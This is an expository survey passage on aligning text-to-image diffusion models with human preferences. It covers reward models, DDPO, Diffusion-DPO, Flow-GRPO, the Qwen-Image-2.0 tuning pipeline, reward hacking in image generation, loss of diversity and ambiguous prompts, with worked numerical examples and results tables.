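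In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected choices from people who wanted the pictures for themselves. In their web app, a user typed a prompt, then chose one of two pictures or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected picture with a new one. The training set had 583,747 choices by 4,375 users. Their reward model, PickScore, is a version of CLIP tuned with a loss modelled on InstructGPT's. For a clear choice this is the Bradley–Terry loss, and for a tie it pushes the two scores together.

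PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5 percent accuracy, compared with 68.0 for human experts and 61.1 for ImageReward. Random guesses scored 56.8 because the scoring gives half a point when only the prediction or only the user's choice is a tie. The "experts" were friends and colleagues of the researchers. Neither they nor PickScore had information about what the user wanted beyond the prompt, so the result shows that PickScore can predict an unknown user's choice slightly better than another person can. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose a better-looking picture than CLIP did, sometimes one that matched the prompt less well.

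Later reward models start from larger networks. *HPSv3* (2025) uses a vision-language model and replaces the single score with a range of likely scores, so comparisons that annotators might disagree on have less influence on training.

### Treating denoising steps as decisions

There were two ways around the missing probability. Xu and colleagues used a method that doesn't need it. A reward model is a neural network, so a program can calculate how each pixel would have to change to raise the score, then work back to how the image model should change. They first had to find out when during denoising a score becomes informative, so they had the model predict the finished picture from various points in a 40-step process. Up to step 15, ImageReward gave all the predictions low scores, and only after step 30 did its scores generally separate good pictures from bad ones. Their method therefore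 picks a random step from 30 to 40, predicts the finished picture from there, and adjusts the model to raise the prediction's score. The layout has mostly formed by then, so this method is presumably better at improving detail than at moving a cube to the other side of a ball.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, kept reinforcement learning and changed what counts as a decision. The whole picture has no usable probability, but each denoising step does. In the standard sampler, the network computes an average $\mu_\theta$ for the next, slightly cleaner picture, and the program adds random noise of a known strength $\sigma_t$. The next picture $x_{t-1}$ therefore comes from a normal distribution, and its log-probability is simple to compute:

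$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c) = -\frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

Their method, DDPO, treats generation as a chain of such decisions, with a reward only at the end:

1. The model generates pictures for a set of prompts, and the program records every intermediate version.
2. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, describes each finished picture in words. The reward is the similarity between this description and the prompt.
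3. For each recorded step, the program works out how to change the network so that the same step becomes more likely, and multiplies this change by the picture's reward.
4. It updates the network with the sum of these changes and generates new pictures.

In symbols, the update follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x_0,c)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right]$$

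where $r(x_0,c)$ is the reward for picture $x_0$ and prompt $c$. Making a step more likely means moving the average $\mu_\theta$ towards the version that the sampler happened to produce, and pictures with high rewards pull harder. Step 3 needs only the value of the reward, so a file size or a human rating would do as well as a neural network. The weakness is that every step shares one reward. If the cube ends up on the wrong side, the last steps, which only sharpened its edges, get the same feedback as the early steps that placed it.

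The training prompts combined 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. Before training, Stable Diffusion v1.4 never managed to draw "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have given the method nothing to reward. The tuned model still learned to draw it, apparently by applying what it had learned from other animals. It also did better on prompts it hadn't been trained on, such as "a duck taking an exam". Black and colleagues compare this to language models that improve in other languages after instruction tuning almost entirely in English.

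Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons, though this style was not part of the reward. Black and colleagues suggest this happened either because animals doing human activities are usually cartoons in the original training data or because LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily. If the second explanation is right, the reward changed the style to make the pictures easier for LLaVA to recognise, and a user who wanted a photograph of a dolphin on a bike would be worse off.

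### Learning from pairs without a reward model

Reinforcement learning is expensive. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, notes that it needs fresh samples for every update and several large models in memory at once. Researchers on language models found a shortcut that they called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the fact that, for any reward $r$, the best possible model under a KL penalty satisfies

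$$r(x,c) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the probability that this best model gives to output $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Since both outputs answer the same prompt, $Z$ cancels:

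$$P(w\succ l) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x_w\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_w\mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x_l\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_l\mid c)}\right)$$

A program can therefore train the generating model directly on human choices, with no reward model in between.

For pictures, the formula again needs probabilities that a diffusion model doesn't provide. Wallace and colleagues solved this in Diffusion-DPO. As *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains, they derived an upper bound on the loss that looks at one denoising step at a time, and then used the ordinary denoising errors in place of the probabilities. Let $e_\theta$ be the squared error of the model in training and $e_{\text{ref}}$ that of a frozen copy of the original, with $w$ for the preferred picture and $l$ for the rejected one. The loss, which *Personalized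 Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) also uses, is

$$L = -\log\sigma(-k\Delta),\qquad \Delta = (e_\theta^{w}-e_{\text{ref}}^{w}) - (e_\theta^{l}-e_{\text{ref}}^{l})$$

where $k$ combines $\beta$ with the number of steps and a weight for the current one. Both models start out identical, so $\Delta$ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the frozen copy has an error of 0.50 on both noisy pictures, and after some training the new model has 0.48 on the preferred picture and 0.51 on the rejected one. Then $\Delta$ is −0.03, and with $k=100$ the loss falls to 0.05.

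The loss would be equally low if both errors had risen, to 0.51 on the preferred picture and 0.54 on the rejected one. The formula rewards a gap between the two and doesn't require the model to get better at drawing what people prefer. *DSPO* criticises using denoising errors in place of probabilities for a different reason, arguing that an estimate introduced to make a language-model method fit can hurt the results. D3PO, another early method, also works without a reward model. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, the main difference is that it takes its noisy pictures from the model's own generation process instead of adding noise to finished pictures. *Using Human Feedback to Fine tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward* (2024), which introduced D3PO, says the obstacle to using DPO directly is the memory needed for denoising.

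Diffusion-DPO does work, to a moderate degree. *ToPO* (2026) tested it on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL, with 851,293 pairs from the Pick-a-Pic data:

| Model | Training | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | none added | 20.54 | 0.07 |
| | Diffusion-DPO | 20.95 | 0.25 |
| SDXL | none added | 21.87 | 0.74 |
| | preferred pictures only | 21.48 | 0.65 |
| | Diffusion-DPO | 22.26 | 0.93 |

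If these scores are on the scale used in PickScore's training, a gain of 0.4 means a user would choose the tuned model's picture about 60 percent of the time. PickScore is also slightly biased towards the method, because it was trained on the same kind of data. The score from ImageReward, which was trained on other annotators' judgements, improved too.

SDXL got worse when it trained on the preferred pictures alone, in the manner of instruction tuning. *Linear-DPO* (2026) notes that early models such as Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL generated the pictures in this dataset, so imitating the winners probably pulled SDXL towards pictures no better than its own, while the comparison between winner and loser still contained useful information. Esser and colleagues applied Diffusion-DPO to Stable Diffusion 3, training a small set of added weights for 2,000 to 4,000 steps. The tuned models generally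 made prettier pictures with better spelling, and people preferred them in a small study with 128 prompts.

### Making a deterministic sampler random

DPO learns from a fixed set of pictures. Newer language models often learn from their own attempts instead, using GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method DeepSeek made well known. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to image models that use flow matching.

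GRPO judges each attempt against others at the same prompt. A picture's advantage is its reward standardised within the group, as in the editing method that counts unintended changes:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose four pictures for "a red cube left of a blue ball" get rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5. The squared distances from it are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05, so the standard deviation is about 0.224. The advantages are:

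| Reward | Distance from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.34 |

Training makes the denoising steps behind the last two pictures more likely and those behind the first two less likely. Rewards of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96 would give the same four advantages, so the method reacts as strongly to tiny differences, including those caused by grader errors, as to large ones. If all four rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from the prompt.

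To make a step more likely, the program again needs the step's probability. A flow-matching model normally has none, because its sampler follows the predicted direction exactly. The same noisy picture always leads to the same next one, and only the starting noise is random. GRPO therefore needs a lot of computation to find the ratio of new to old probabilities, which it uses to limit the size of each update. The model also explores too little, since it can't try different continuations from the same point.

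Liu and colleagues therefore add randomness to every step. For a step of size $h$ from noise towards the picture, their rule is

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\,v_\theta - \frac{h\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat n + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,\epsilon$$

The first two terms are the ordinary step along the predicted direction $v_\theta$. The last term adds fresh noise $\epsilon$ of strength $\sigma_t$. Fresh noise alone would leave the picture too noisy for the next step, so the third term removes some of the old noise, using the model's current estimate of the starting noise, $\hat n = x_t+(1-t)v_\theta$. In theory, with very small steps, the noisy pictures at each stage have the same overall distribution as before, although any single picture takes a different path. Each step is now sampled from a normal distribution, as in DDPO.

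With too little noise, the model improved slowly, and with far too much, the pictures became so poor that they received no reward. Training on rougher pictures, made with 10 denoising steps instead of the usual 40, was more than four times faster and reached the same final reward. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) offers an alternative that keeps the sampler deterministic.

Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using rewards from GenEval's own detector. An image showing three giraffes when the prompt asked for four would earn 0.75. The table shows results before and after tuning. The lettering result comes from a separate run that rewarded images for how accurately they reproduced a given text.

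| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 63% | 95% |
| GenEval, kinds of object not used in tuning | 64% | 90% |
| Counts of five or six, after tuning on two to four | 13% | 48% |
| Lettering | 59% | 92% |
| T2I-CompBench++, spatial relations | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| T2I-CompBench++, texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |

GenEval's ageing detector fails many correct pictures by strong models, so a model that reaches 95 percent has probably learned, in part, to draw objects in a way that the detector recognises. But the tuned model also nearly doubled its score for spatial relations on T2I-CompBench++, whose objects and relations differ substantially from those in the tuning prompts, so it learned something more general about position too. Without the KL penalty, the model still reached 95 percent, but an automatic rating of picture quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77, an instance of reward hacking.

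These results also help explain why models misplace objects. Liu and colleagues raised a model's GenEval score for position from 24 to 99 percent without new captions or a new text encoder. At least for short prompts, the untuned model must already have received enough information about position but failed to use it.

### A complete industrial example

In June 2026, Xu and colleagues at Alibaba described how they tuned Qwen-Image-2.0. They combined most of the methods above at full scale and trained all the model's weights, whereas earlier studies had mostly trained small sets of added weights.

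They began with the rewards, which they kept separate for the two tasks:

| Task | Reward | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | alignment | objects and counts first, then attributes, positions and actions |
| Generation | aesthetic | composition, light and texture |
| Generation | portrait | facial attractiveness, skin and hair, correct anatomy |
| Editing | instruction following | whether the requested change is there and the picture holds together |
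| Editing | face identity | whether the person is still the same |

A face-comparison network computes the last reward, because a vision-language model missed small changes. Vision-language models compute the other rewards, and they generate written reasoning before giving a score.

Here the Qwen team departed from the language-model method. They trained one reward model on pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss and another on absolute ratings, for which annotators scored single pictures from 1 to 5. The second model assigns a probability to each possible score, and the reward is the probability-weighted average. For example, 10 percent for a 3, 60 percent for a 4 and 30 percent for a 5 give a reward of 4.2. Training with absolute ratings produced better texture and fewer flaws. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a rating records how good a picture is, while a pair records only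 which of two is better. The Bradley–Terry loss does indeed make no distinction between a pair of excellent pictures and a pair of bad ones. However, the evidence for the improvement is a handful of sample pictures, and the two sets of annotators followed different instructions, with prompt match ranked first for the pairs and absent from the ratings.

The reinforcement learning itself follows Flow-GRPO, with each reward standardised within its group before the program adds them up. Several adjustments were necessary:

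- Prompts. The team kept only prompts for which the base model's best and worst attempts differed enough in reward, since equal rewards teach nothing.
- Guidance. Classifier-free guidance has no counterpart in the basic language-model recipe. With guidance in both generation and training, the pictures collapsed. With none in either, the model gradually forgot artistic styles and famous faces. The team used it to generate the pictures and left it out of the update.
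- Steps. Training on all 40 denoising steps soon raised the rewards at the expense of the pictures, so they trained on a selection, mostly early steps in which the layout forms.

This produced two models, one good at generation and one good at editing, and each could be worse than before at the other's task. To merge them, the team trained a third model, the student, starting from the base model. The student generates a picture, and at every step of its own path the program compares its predicted direction with that of the teacher for the task in hand:

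$$L = \sum_{n}\lVert v_{\text{student}}(x_{t_n},t_n,c) - v_{\text{teacher}}(x_{t_n},t_n,c)\rVert^2$$

On-policy distillation also came from language models. The student trains on its own path, so it learns to correct its own mistakes. Only the teachers use guidance, so the student also learns to produce guided results from a single guess per step.

The merged model's Elo rating rose from 1,115 to 1,193 in a public arena for generation, and from 1,256 to 1,349 in one for editing. By the standard formula, it should beat its untuned version in about 61 percent of votes on generation and 63 percent on editing. On Qwen-Image-Bench, where a judge model scores pictures from 0 to 100, the overall score rose from 55.2 to 57.8. Creative generation improved most, by 6.7 points, and realism improved by 4.3. Prompt following, which the team calls its most fundamental goal, improved by only 1.6. OpenAI's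 GPT Image 2 scored 64.7. Its lead, which comes from better training before this stage or better tuning that OpenAI hasn't described, is larger than the gain from Alibaba's second stage.

### Did one model replace four lines of work?

Li and colleagues' forecast of a second training stage has come true. Qwen-Image-2.0 learns first from captioned pictures and then from human preferences. They were also largely right about inputs, since many current models accept text and pictures in one prompt and use the wording to determine what the pictures are for. Editing and customisation have nearly become one task. The Qwen team's examples of editing include requests for the same man in a new studio portrait and for the same person in three new poses, which would have counted as customisation in 2023. Their system has no separate reward for layout, which appears only as one item under alignment.

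Li and colleagues forecast a single tuning stage on data from all the tasks, like instruction tuning for language models, but the actual process was less unified. When the Qwen team trained one model on both tasks with all the rewards together, it improved on the base model but did worse than the merged model. Faces drifted and complex edits were left incomplete. The team blames conflicts between the goals. It shows sample pictures but gives no scores, so the size of the difference is unknown. Some new models don't try to combine the tasks. MOSS-Image, from October 2026, can't take a picture as input.

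Special tools survive where users need precision:

| Task | What a general model now does | Where people still add something |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt adherence | most everyday prompts | exact counts and calculations, where a language model that writes drawing code does better |
| Layout control | positions described in words, and in some models coordinates | exact regions, through adapters |
| Editing | changes requested in plain language | untouched backgrounds, through masks, and long chains of edits, through extra training |
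| Customisation | a few reference pictures | several people at once, through added weights |

Layout control is the least integrated into the base model, since Qwen-Image still needs an adapter to accept a region for each object. Most users will never need the adapter because the base model already handles simple requests, such as one car above another. A designer who has to leave a particular space free for a headline may need it.

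## What happens when a score stands in for what users want?

Rewards can rise while the pictures get worse, as the tuning of Qwen-Image-2.0 showed. This problem is known as reward hacking. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model getting worse at a goal because it was trained on an imperfect stand-in for that goal. This can happen without the model planning to cheat. If brighter pictures happen to score slightly higher, training makes bright pictures more common, whatever the user asked for.

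### One model, four rewards

Hong and colleagues tuned Janus-Pro, an open model that predicts a picture piece by piece, for about 3,000 steps under each of four rewards:

- HPS, a reward model trained on human preferences
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects
- ORM, a vision-language model tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

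Each reward mainly improved what it measured. Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the scores for correct composition and match with the prompt. The pictures had oversaturated colours, and the results began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Training on the detector or on ORM raised the composition and prompt-match scores but lowered the scores for human preference, aesthetics and image quality. These pictures were simple scenes with the requested object in the middle. Combining the rewards gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours were still oversaturated.

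Under all four rewards, the model also produced warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. To see why training hadn't removed such artefacts, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures, each pair sharing a prompt but with an artefact in only one picture. They checked which picture ranked higher on each existing score, counting a tie as half.

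| Score | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |

Random guessing would get 50 percent. The detector and ORM mostly gave ties, presumably because they still count a warped racket as a racket. The two lowest-ranked scores, which rate aesthetics and image quality, favoured the flawed pictures.

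Tuning on such rewards can still be worthwhile for a weak model. On a benchmark graded by GPT-4o, the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro improved on every measure, including realism, under every reward. The 7-billion-parameter version started with higher scores, and HPS training raised its aesthetic score from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered its realism from 0.55 to 0.47.

### Tiny differences, full-size updates

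Part of the problem may come from how GRPO standardises each picture's reward within its group, which includes dividing by the group's standard deviation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pref-GRPO* that when pictures are almost equally good, this can magnify small differences between their rewards.

Suppose four pictures get rewards of 0.701, 0.702, 0.703 and 0.704. The mean is 0.7025 and the standard deviation is about 0.0011, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The earlier example had the same advantages, although its rewards, from 0.2 to 0.8, were 200 times further apart. Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage".

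The division also magnifies errors in the reward model. If the reward model gives the worst of the four pictures an extra 0.004 for richer colours, that picture's reward becomes 0.705, the highest in the group, and its advantage rises from −1.34 to 1.34. Training then makes the picture more likely instead of less likely. In the group with rewards from 0.2 to 0.8, the same bonus would leave the worst picture's advantage at −1.34.

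When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 scores, the reward kept rising even as the images became severely oversaturated at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images gradually became unnaturally dark. They degraded sooner with HPSv2, whose scores within a group were closer together, which is consistent with the explanation.

Their remedy, Pref-GRPO, has a model compare every pair of pictures in the group and sets each picture's reward to the share of comparisons it wins. This avoided both colour drifts. On UniGenBench, the forerunner of UniGenBench++, the tuned model scored 69.5, compared with 63.6 after training on UnifiedReward's scores and 61.3 before any tuning.

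Wang and colleagues credit the wider spread of win rates, but that can't be the whole reason. If four pictures have a clear order, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which standardise to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 again. In a control experiment, converting UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates reduced the darkening in the sample pictures, perhaps because a single extreme score then counts for less. But the conversion raised the benchmark score only from 63.6 to 64.3, so most of the improvement in prompt following came from using a better comparison model.

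The effect also depends on how the software scales the scores. According to *CANDOR* (2026), the Flow-GRPO code subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which covers many prompts. If that standard deviation were 0.1, the four pictures would have advantages between −0.015 and 0.015, and the colour bonus would hardly matter.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, suggest another cause. Some prompts allow higher scores than others, so a foggy street might never score as well as a sunlit portrait. Many methods minimise $C - R$, the gap between the reward $R$ and one constant target $C$ for all prompts. The constant doesn't affect the direction of training, so the loss keeps pushing the foggy street's score up even when the only way to raise it is to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Ba and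 colleagues instead give each prompt its own targets, taken from the best of a set of pictures made before training.

### Adding a second score

One remedy is to train on several rewards, so that one can measure what another misses, but rewards often conflict. Ba and colleagues trained a model on CLIP similarity alone for 400 steps, which raised that score by 7.3 percent but lowered two human-preference scores by 2.8 and 4.4 percent. Even with their method for balancing rewards, only 48 percent of pictures beat the baseline on two scores at once, and only 17 percent did so on four.

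A new reward helps more when it measures something the others miss. Hong and colleagues had a vision-language model answer whether a picture contained unrealistic artefacts, and refined the wording of the question with about 200 labelled pictures. The reward is the probability of the answer "no". It favoured the clean picture in 80 percent of the pairs. These are GPT-4o's grades for the larger Janus-Pro, on a scale from 0 to 1:

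| Training reward | Match with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and artefact check | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS, Grounding DINO and artefact check | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The artefact check restored the lost realism but somewhat reduced aesthetics, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. The check is still a learned score that ranks a fifth of the pairs wrongly, so longer training could also raise this score without improving the images.

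The final evaluation also needs a score that training hasn't used. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) tested a Stable Diffusion 3.5 model that Flow-GRPO had tuned on GenEval's detector. It compared one picture from the tuned model with the best of 16 from the untuned model, as chosen by a vision-language model. People judged the tuned model's picture correct 5.5 percentage points more often. When a different detector applied GenEval's rules, the lead was 10.8 points. That detector passed 90 percent of the tuned model's correct pictures but only 79 percent of the untuned model's, mainly because of how it judged colours. A judge similar to the one used in training can therefore make tuning look about twice as useful as people find it.

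### When the user wants an ugly picture

To see how often average taste overrides a prompt, Guo and colleagues had each generator draw one picture from an ordinary caption and one from its unattractive version, which asked for qualities such as blur, dim light or a sad mood. A vision-language model then chose the picture that better fitted the unattractive prompt, and its ratings agreed strongly with human ones. The researchers used these choices as the correct answers for the reward models:

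| Model | Picked the better-fitting picture |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP learned to match pictures with text and had no training on preferences. Several of the reward models are versions of BLIP or CLIP tuned on preferences, and that tuning made them worse at this task, so the prompts weren't too hard for them to understand.

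The generators also differed. The next table gives their average HPSv3 scores, with both pictures scored against the ordinary caption. A generator that follows the unattractive prompt should show a large drop in score.

| Generator | Ordinary prompt | Unattractive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 |
| the same, tuned on GenEval | 11.5 | 6.6 |
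| the same, tuned on PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| the same, tuned with Pref-GRPO | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| the same, tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 13.9 | 12.8 |

Tuning on GenEval, which checks objects and their positions, made little difference. Tuning on general preference made pictures prettier even when the prompt asked for the opposite. The last model in the table was the most extreme, and in about 64 percent of cases its second picture fitted the unattractive prompt no better than its first. Pref-GRPO, which fixed the colour drifts, made the model slightly less responsive to these prompts than plain FLUX.1-dev. The model tuned on PickScore still changed its pictures in the requested direction about as often as its base model did, but by a smaller amount.

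The bias extends to emotions. Guo and colleagues prompted models for faces with particular expressions and used BLIP to score how clearly each face showed the emotion. The FLUX model tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scored 0.61 for happy faces and 0.27 for angry ones, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 0.62 and 0.89. When a prompt asked for an angry face, HPSv3 scored the angry picture above the happy one only 19 percent of the time.

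The same problem occurs with real photographs. The researchers collected 2,928 photographs with intentional blur, grain, odd exposure and similar qualities, and generated a clean picture of each scene from a prompt that didn't mention the style. HPSv3 scored both pictures against a prompt that asked for the style, and rated the clean one 5.9 points higher on average.

There is a good case for general taste as a default. Someone who types "a dog in a garden" has said nothing about light or sharpness, and most people would rather get a pleasant picture than a blurred one. Guo and colleagues consider the objection that pleasing the majority is a practical design choice. They accept general taste as a default but insist that it should give way when the prompt explicitly asks for something else. They also consider the objection that the "unattractive" qualities they tested are really technical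 flaws. They reply that only a lack of clarity might count as a flaw, and that photographers often blur pictures on purpose.

They also argue that the majority loses nothing if a model can do both, and their data support this. Nano Banana's ordinary pictures score about as well as FLUX.1-dev's, and it follows prompts for unattractive pictures far better. They further claim that models which override such prompts gradually push users towards the majority's taste, but their experiments don't test this.

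### A checklist, a label and a veto

A training method therefore has to account for how much freedom a prompt leaves. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) designed their rewards to do this. Several of them work at Arena, which runs a public voting site of the kind described earlier. The team trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from the site, covering more than 100 image models.

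Tuning FLUX.2-dev on the new reward model alone barely helped, even with this much data. The reward kept rising, but picture quality soon levelled off and then fell. The best version won 50.7 percent of comparisons with the untuned model. The tuning method divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so the amplification within groups that Wang and colleagues describe can hardly be the main cause.

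The full recipe adds two checklists and a veto:

1. Before training, a language model turns each of 10,000 prompts into a checklist of requested content, with 18 questions on average.
2. A language model also labels each prompt strict, neutral or open. "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, and "cat in red moccasins" is open.
3. Strict prompts also use a checklist of unwanted content, such as decorations that the user didn't ask for.
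4. During training, the image model makes 24 pictures for each prompt. A vision-language model answers the questions, and each checklist's reward is the share of questions passed.
5. The program standardises the preference score and the two checklist rewards separately.
6. Detectors look for known exploits. If they find one, the program removes any positive preference reward.

The total reward is

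$$R = z_{\text{pref}} - v\max(z_{\text{pref}},0) + z_{\text{wanted}} + g\,z_{\text{unwanted}}$$

where each $z$ is a standardised reward, $v$ is 1 if a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise, and $g$ is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for the rest. Suppose a picture for an open prompt has a preference reward of 1.5 and a requested-content reward of 0.2. Its total is 1.7, but if it contains garbled lettering that nobody asked for, the total drops to 0.2. Avoiding an exploit earns nothing extra, so the detectors don't become one more score to maximise.

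Ban and colleagues chose the exploits by examining 205 failures of an earlier version. Besides garbled lettering, they found that images drifted towards photographic realism when the prompt asked for an illustration. The table shows how often each version beat untuned FLUX.2-dev on 1,000 prompts, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash. The figures are probably a little high, because each comes from the best of five checkpoints, chosen on the same prompts.

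| Rewards | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% |
| Requested content only | 36.6% |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9% |
| the same, plus unwanted content on all prompts | 60.5% |
| the same, plus unwanted content on strict prompts only | 64.2% |
| the strict-only version, with exploits vetoed | 63.5% |
| the strict-only version, with a reward for avoiding exploits | 52.6% |
| Average of the strict-only models with and without the veto | 66.0% |

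The strict label matters because penalising additions on every prompt also removed background detail that suited the picture, leaving a flat white field in one example. How the detectors enter the reward matters even more, because using them as an extra reward undid most of the gain.

On the Arena leaderboard, where people vote, the averaged model scored 1,202 points, 69 more than the untuned model. By the standard Elo formula, it should win about 60 percent of votes between the two. The version without the veto scored 1,190, and the margins of error are about 13 points, so the 12-point difference doesn't show that the veto helped. The votes used in training also came from Arena, so the result shows that the recipe suits Arena's users but is weaker evidence about other people. On a second base model, Ideogram 4, the gain was only about 20 points, and the team had to add a reward for lettering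 because tuning made the lettering worse.

To check the labels, two of the researchers classified 400 prompts themselves, without asking the people who had written them. They agreed with the language model on 89.5 percent of prompts when choosing between strict and not strict, and on 77.8 percent when using all three labels. Calling every prompt "not strict" would have matched the researchers' two-way labels 69.5 percent of the time. The language model missed 22 of the 122 prompts that the researchers considered strict.

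### Good pictures that all look alike

None of these rewards measures how much a model's pictures differ from one another, so a model can lose variety without lowering its reward. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, generated eight pictures for each of 200 prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, before and after Flow-GRPO tuning on GenEval. The average difference between pictures for the same prompt, measured with DINOv2, fell by a third, from 0.36 to 0.24. Part of this drop comes from fewer mistakes, since wrong pictures vary more. The drop was largest for prompts about spatial relations, where the tuned model had learned to put objects in the right places but used one stereotyped layout.

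*DiverseGRPO* (2025) explains why this happens. If a prompt has several kinds of good picture, a model that only maximises its average reward will end up drawing the kind that scores highest, however small its lead. The KL penalty, which keeps the tuned model close to the original, softens this. By the formula behind DPO, the best model under a penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies each picture's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Take three kinds of picture that are equally common at first:

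| Reward | Share with β = 0.1 | Share with β = 0.01 | Share with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 37% | 67% | 100% |
| 0.79 | 33% | 24% | 0% |
| 0.78 | 30% | 9% | 0% |

Zhang and Liu also examined a version tuned without the penalty. It passed the detector's test 92 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for the version with the penalty, but every picture had the same pale background, and pictures made from the same prompt had nearly identical compositions.

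Low diversity can have causes other than reinforcement learning. In a few examples in *PromptRL* (2026), pictures that FLUX.1-dev made from the same prompt had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.93, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for Stable Diffusion v1.5. The paper notes that when all the pictures in a group look alike, their rewards provide little useful information. Those rewards are also likely to be close together, and dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies errors most when they are.

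Rewarding variety directly can produce images that don't match what the user asked for. *T-DIG* (2026) trains a language model to write varied prompts for an image model. With a reward for diversity alone, the pictures differed much more but stopped following the original prompt, with a VQAScore of only 0.228. A penalty for ignoring the prompt raised the score to 0.857, but the rewritten prompts grew to 123 words on average and added changes nobody had requested.

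Other methods change the tuning of the image model itself. The method in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) produced 35 percent more diversity on average, and 21 percent more reward, than the tuning methods it was compared with. The rewards were PickScore and HPSv2, so the higher scores don't establish that people liked the pictures more. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) warns that tuning for diversity can also weaken a model's safeguards against violent or pornographic pictures.

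More variety is useful only if it is the kind the user wants. In T-DIG's user study, people could name what should vary, and 89 percent found this more useful than generating several pictures from the same prompt.

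## What if the prompt does not say what the user wants?

A model can follow a prompt perfectly and still disappoint, because the prompt fits many pictures and the user wants only some of them. There are three different reasons for this:

- The words are ambiguous. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Copilot*, give the example "The Mustang thundered across the open plain", which could be about a horse or a car. Most of the models they tried drew a car, and FLUX.1-dev drew both.
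- The prompt leaves a detail open. "An astronaut with a flag patch" is clear English but doesn't name a country. Google's Imagen 3 drew an American flag, and the Chinese model HunyuanDiT drew a Chinese one.
- The user hasn't formed the wish yet. Someone may discover that they want a mural in their bedroom only when they see one. Yan and Cheng note that people often work out their goals by generating a picture, looking at it and revising.

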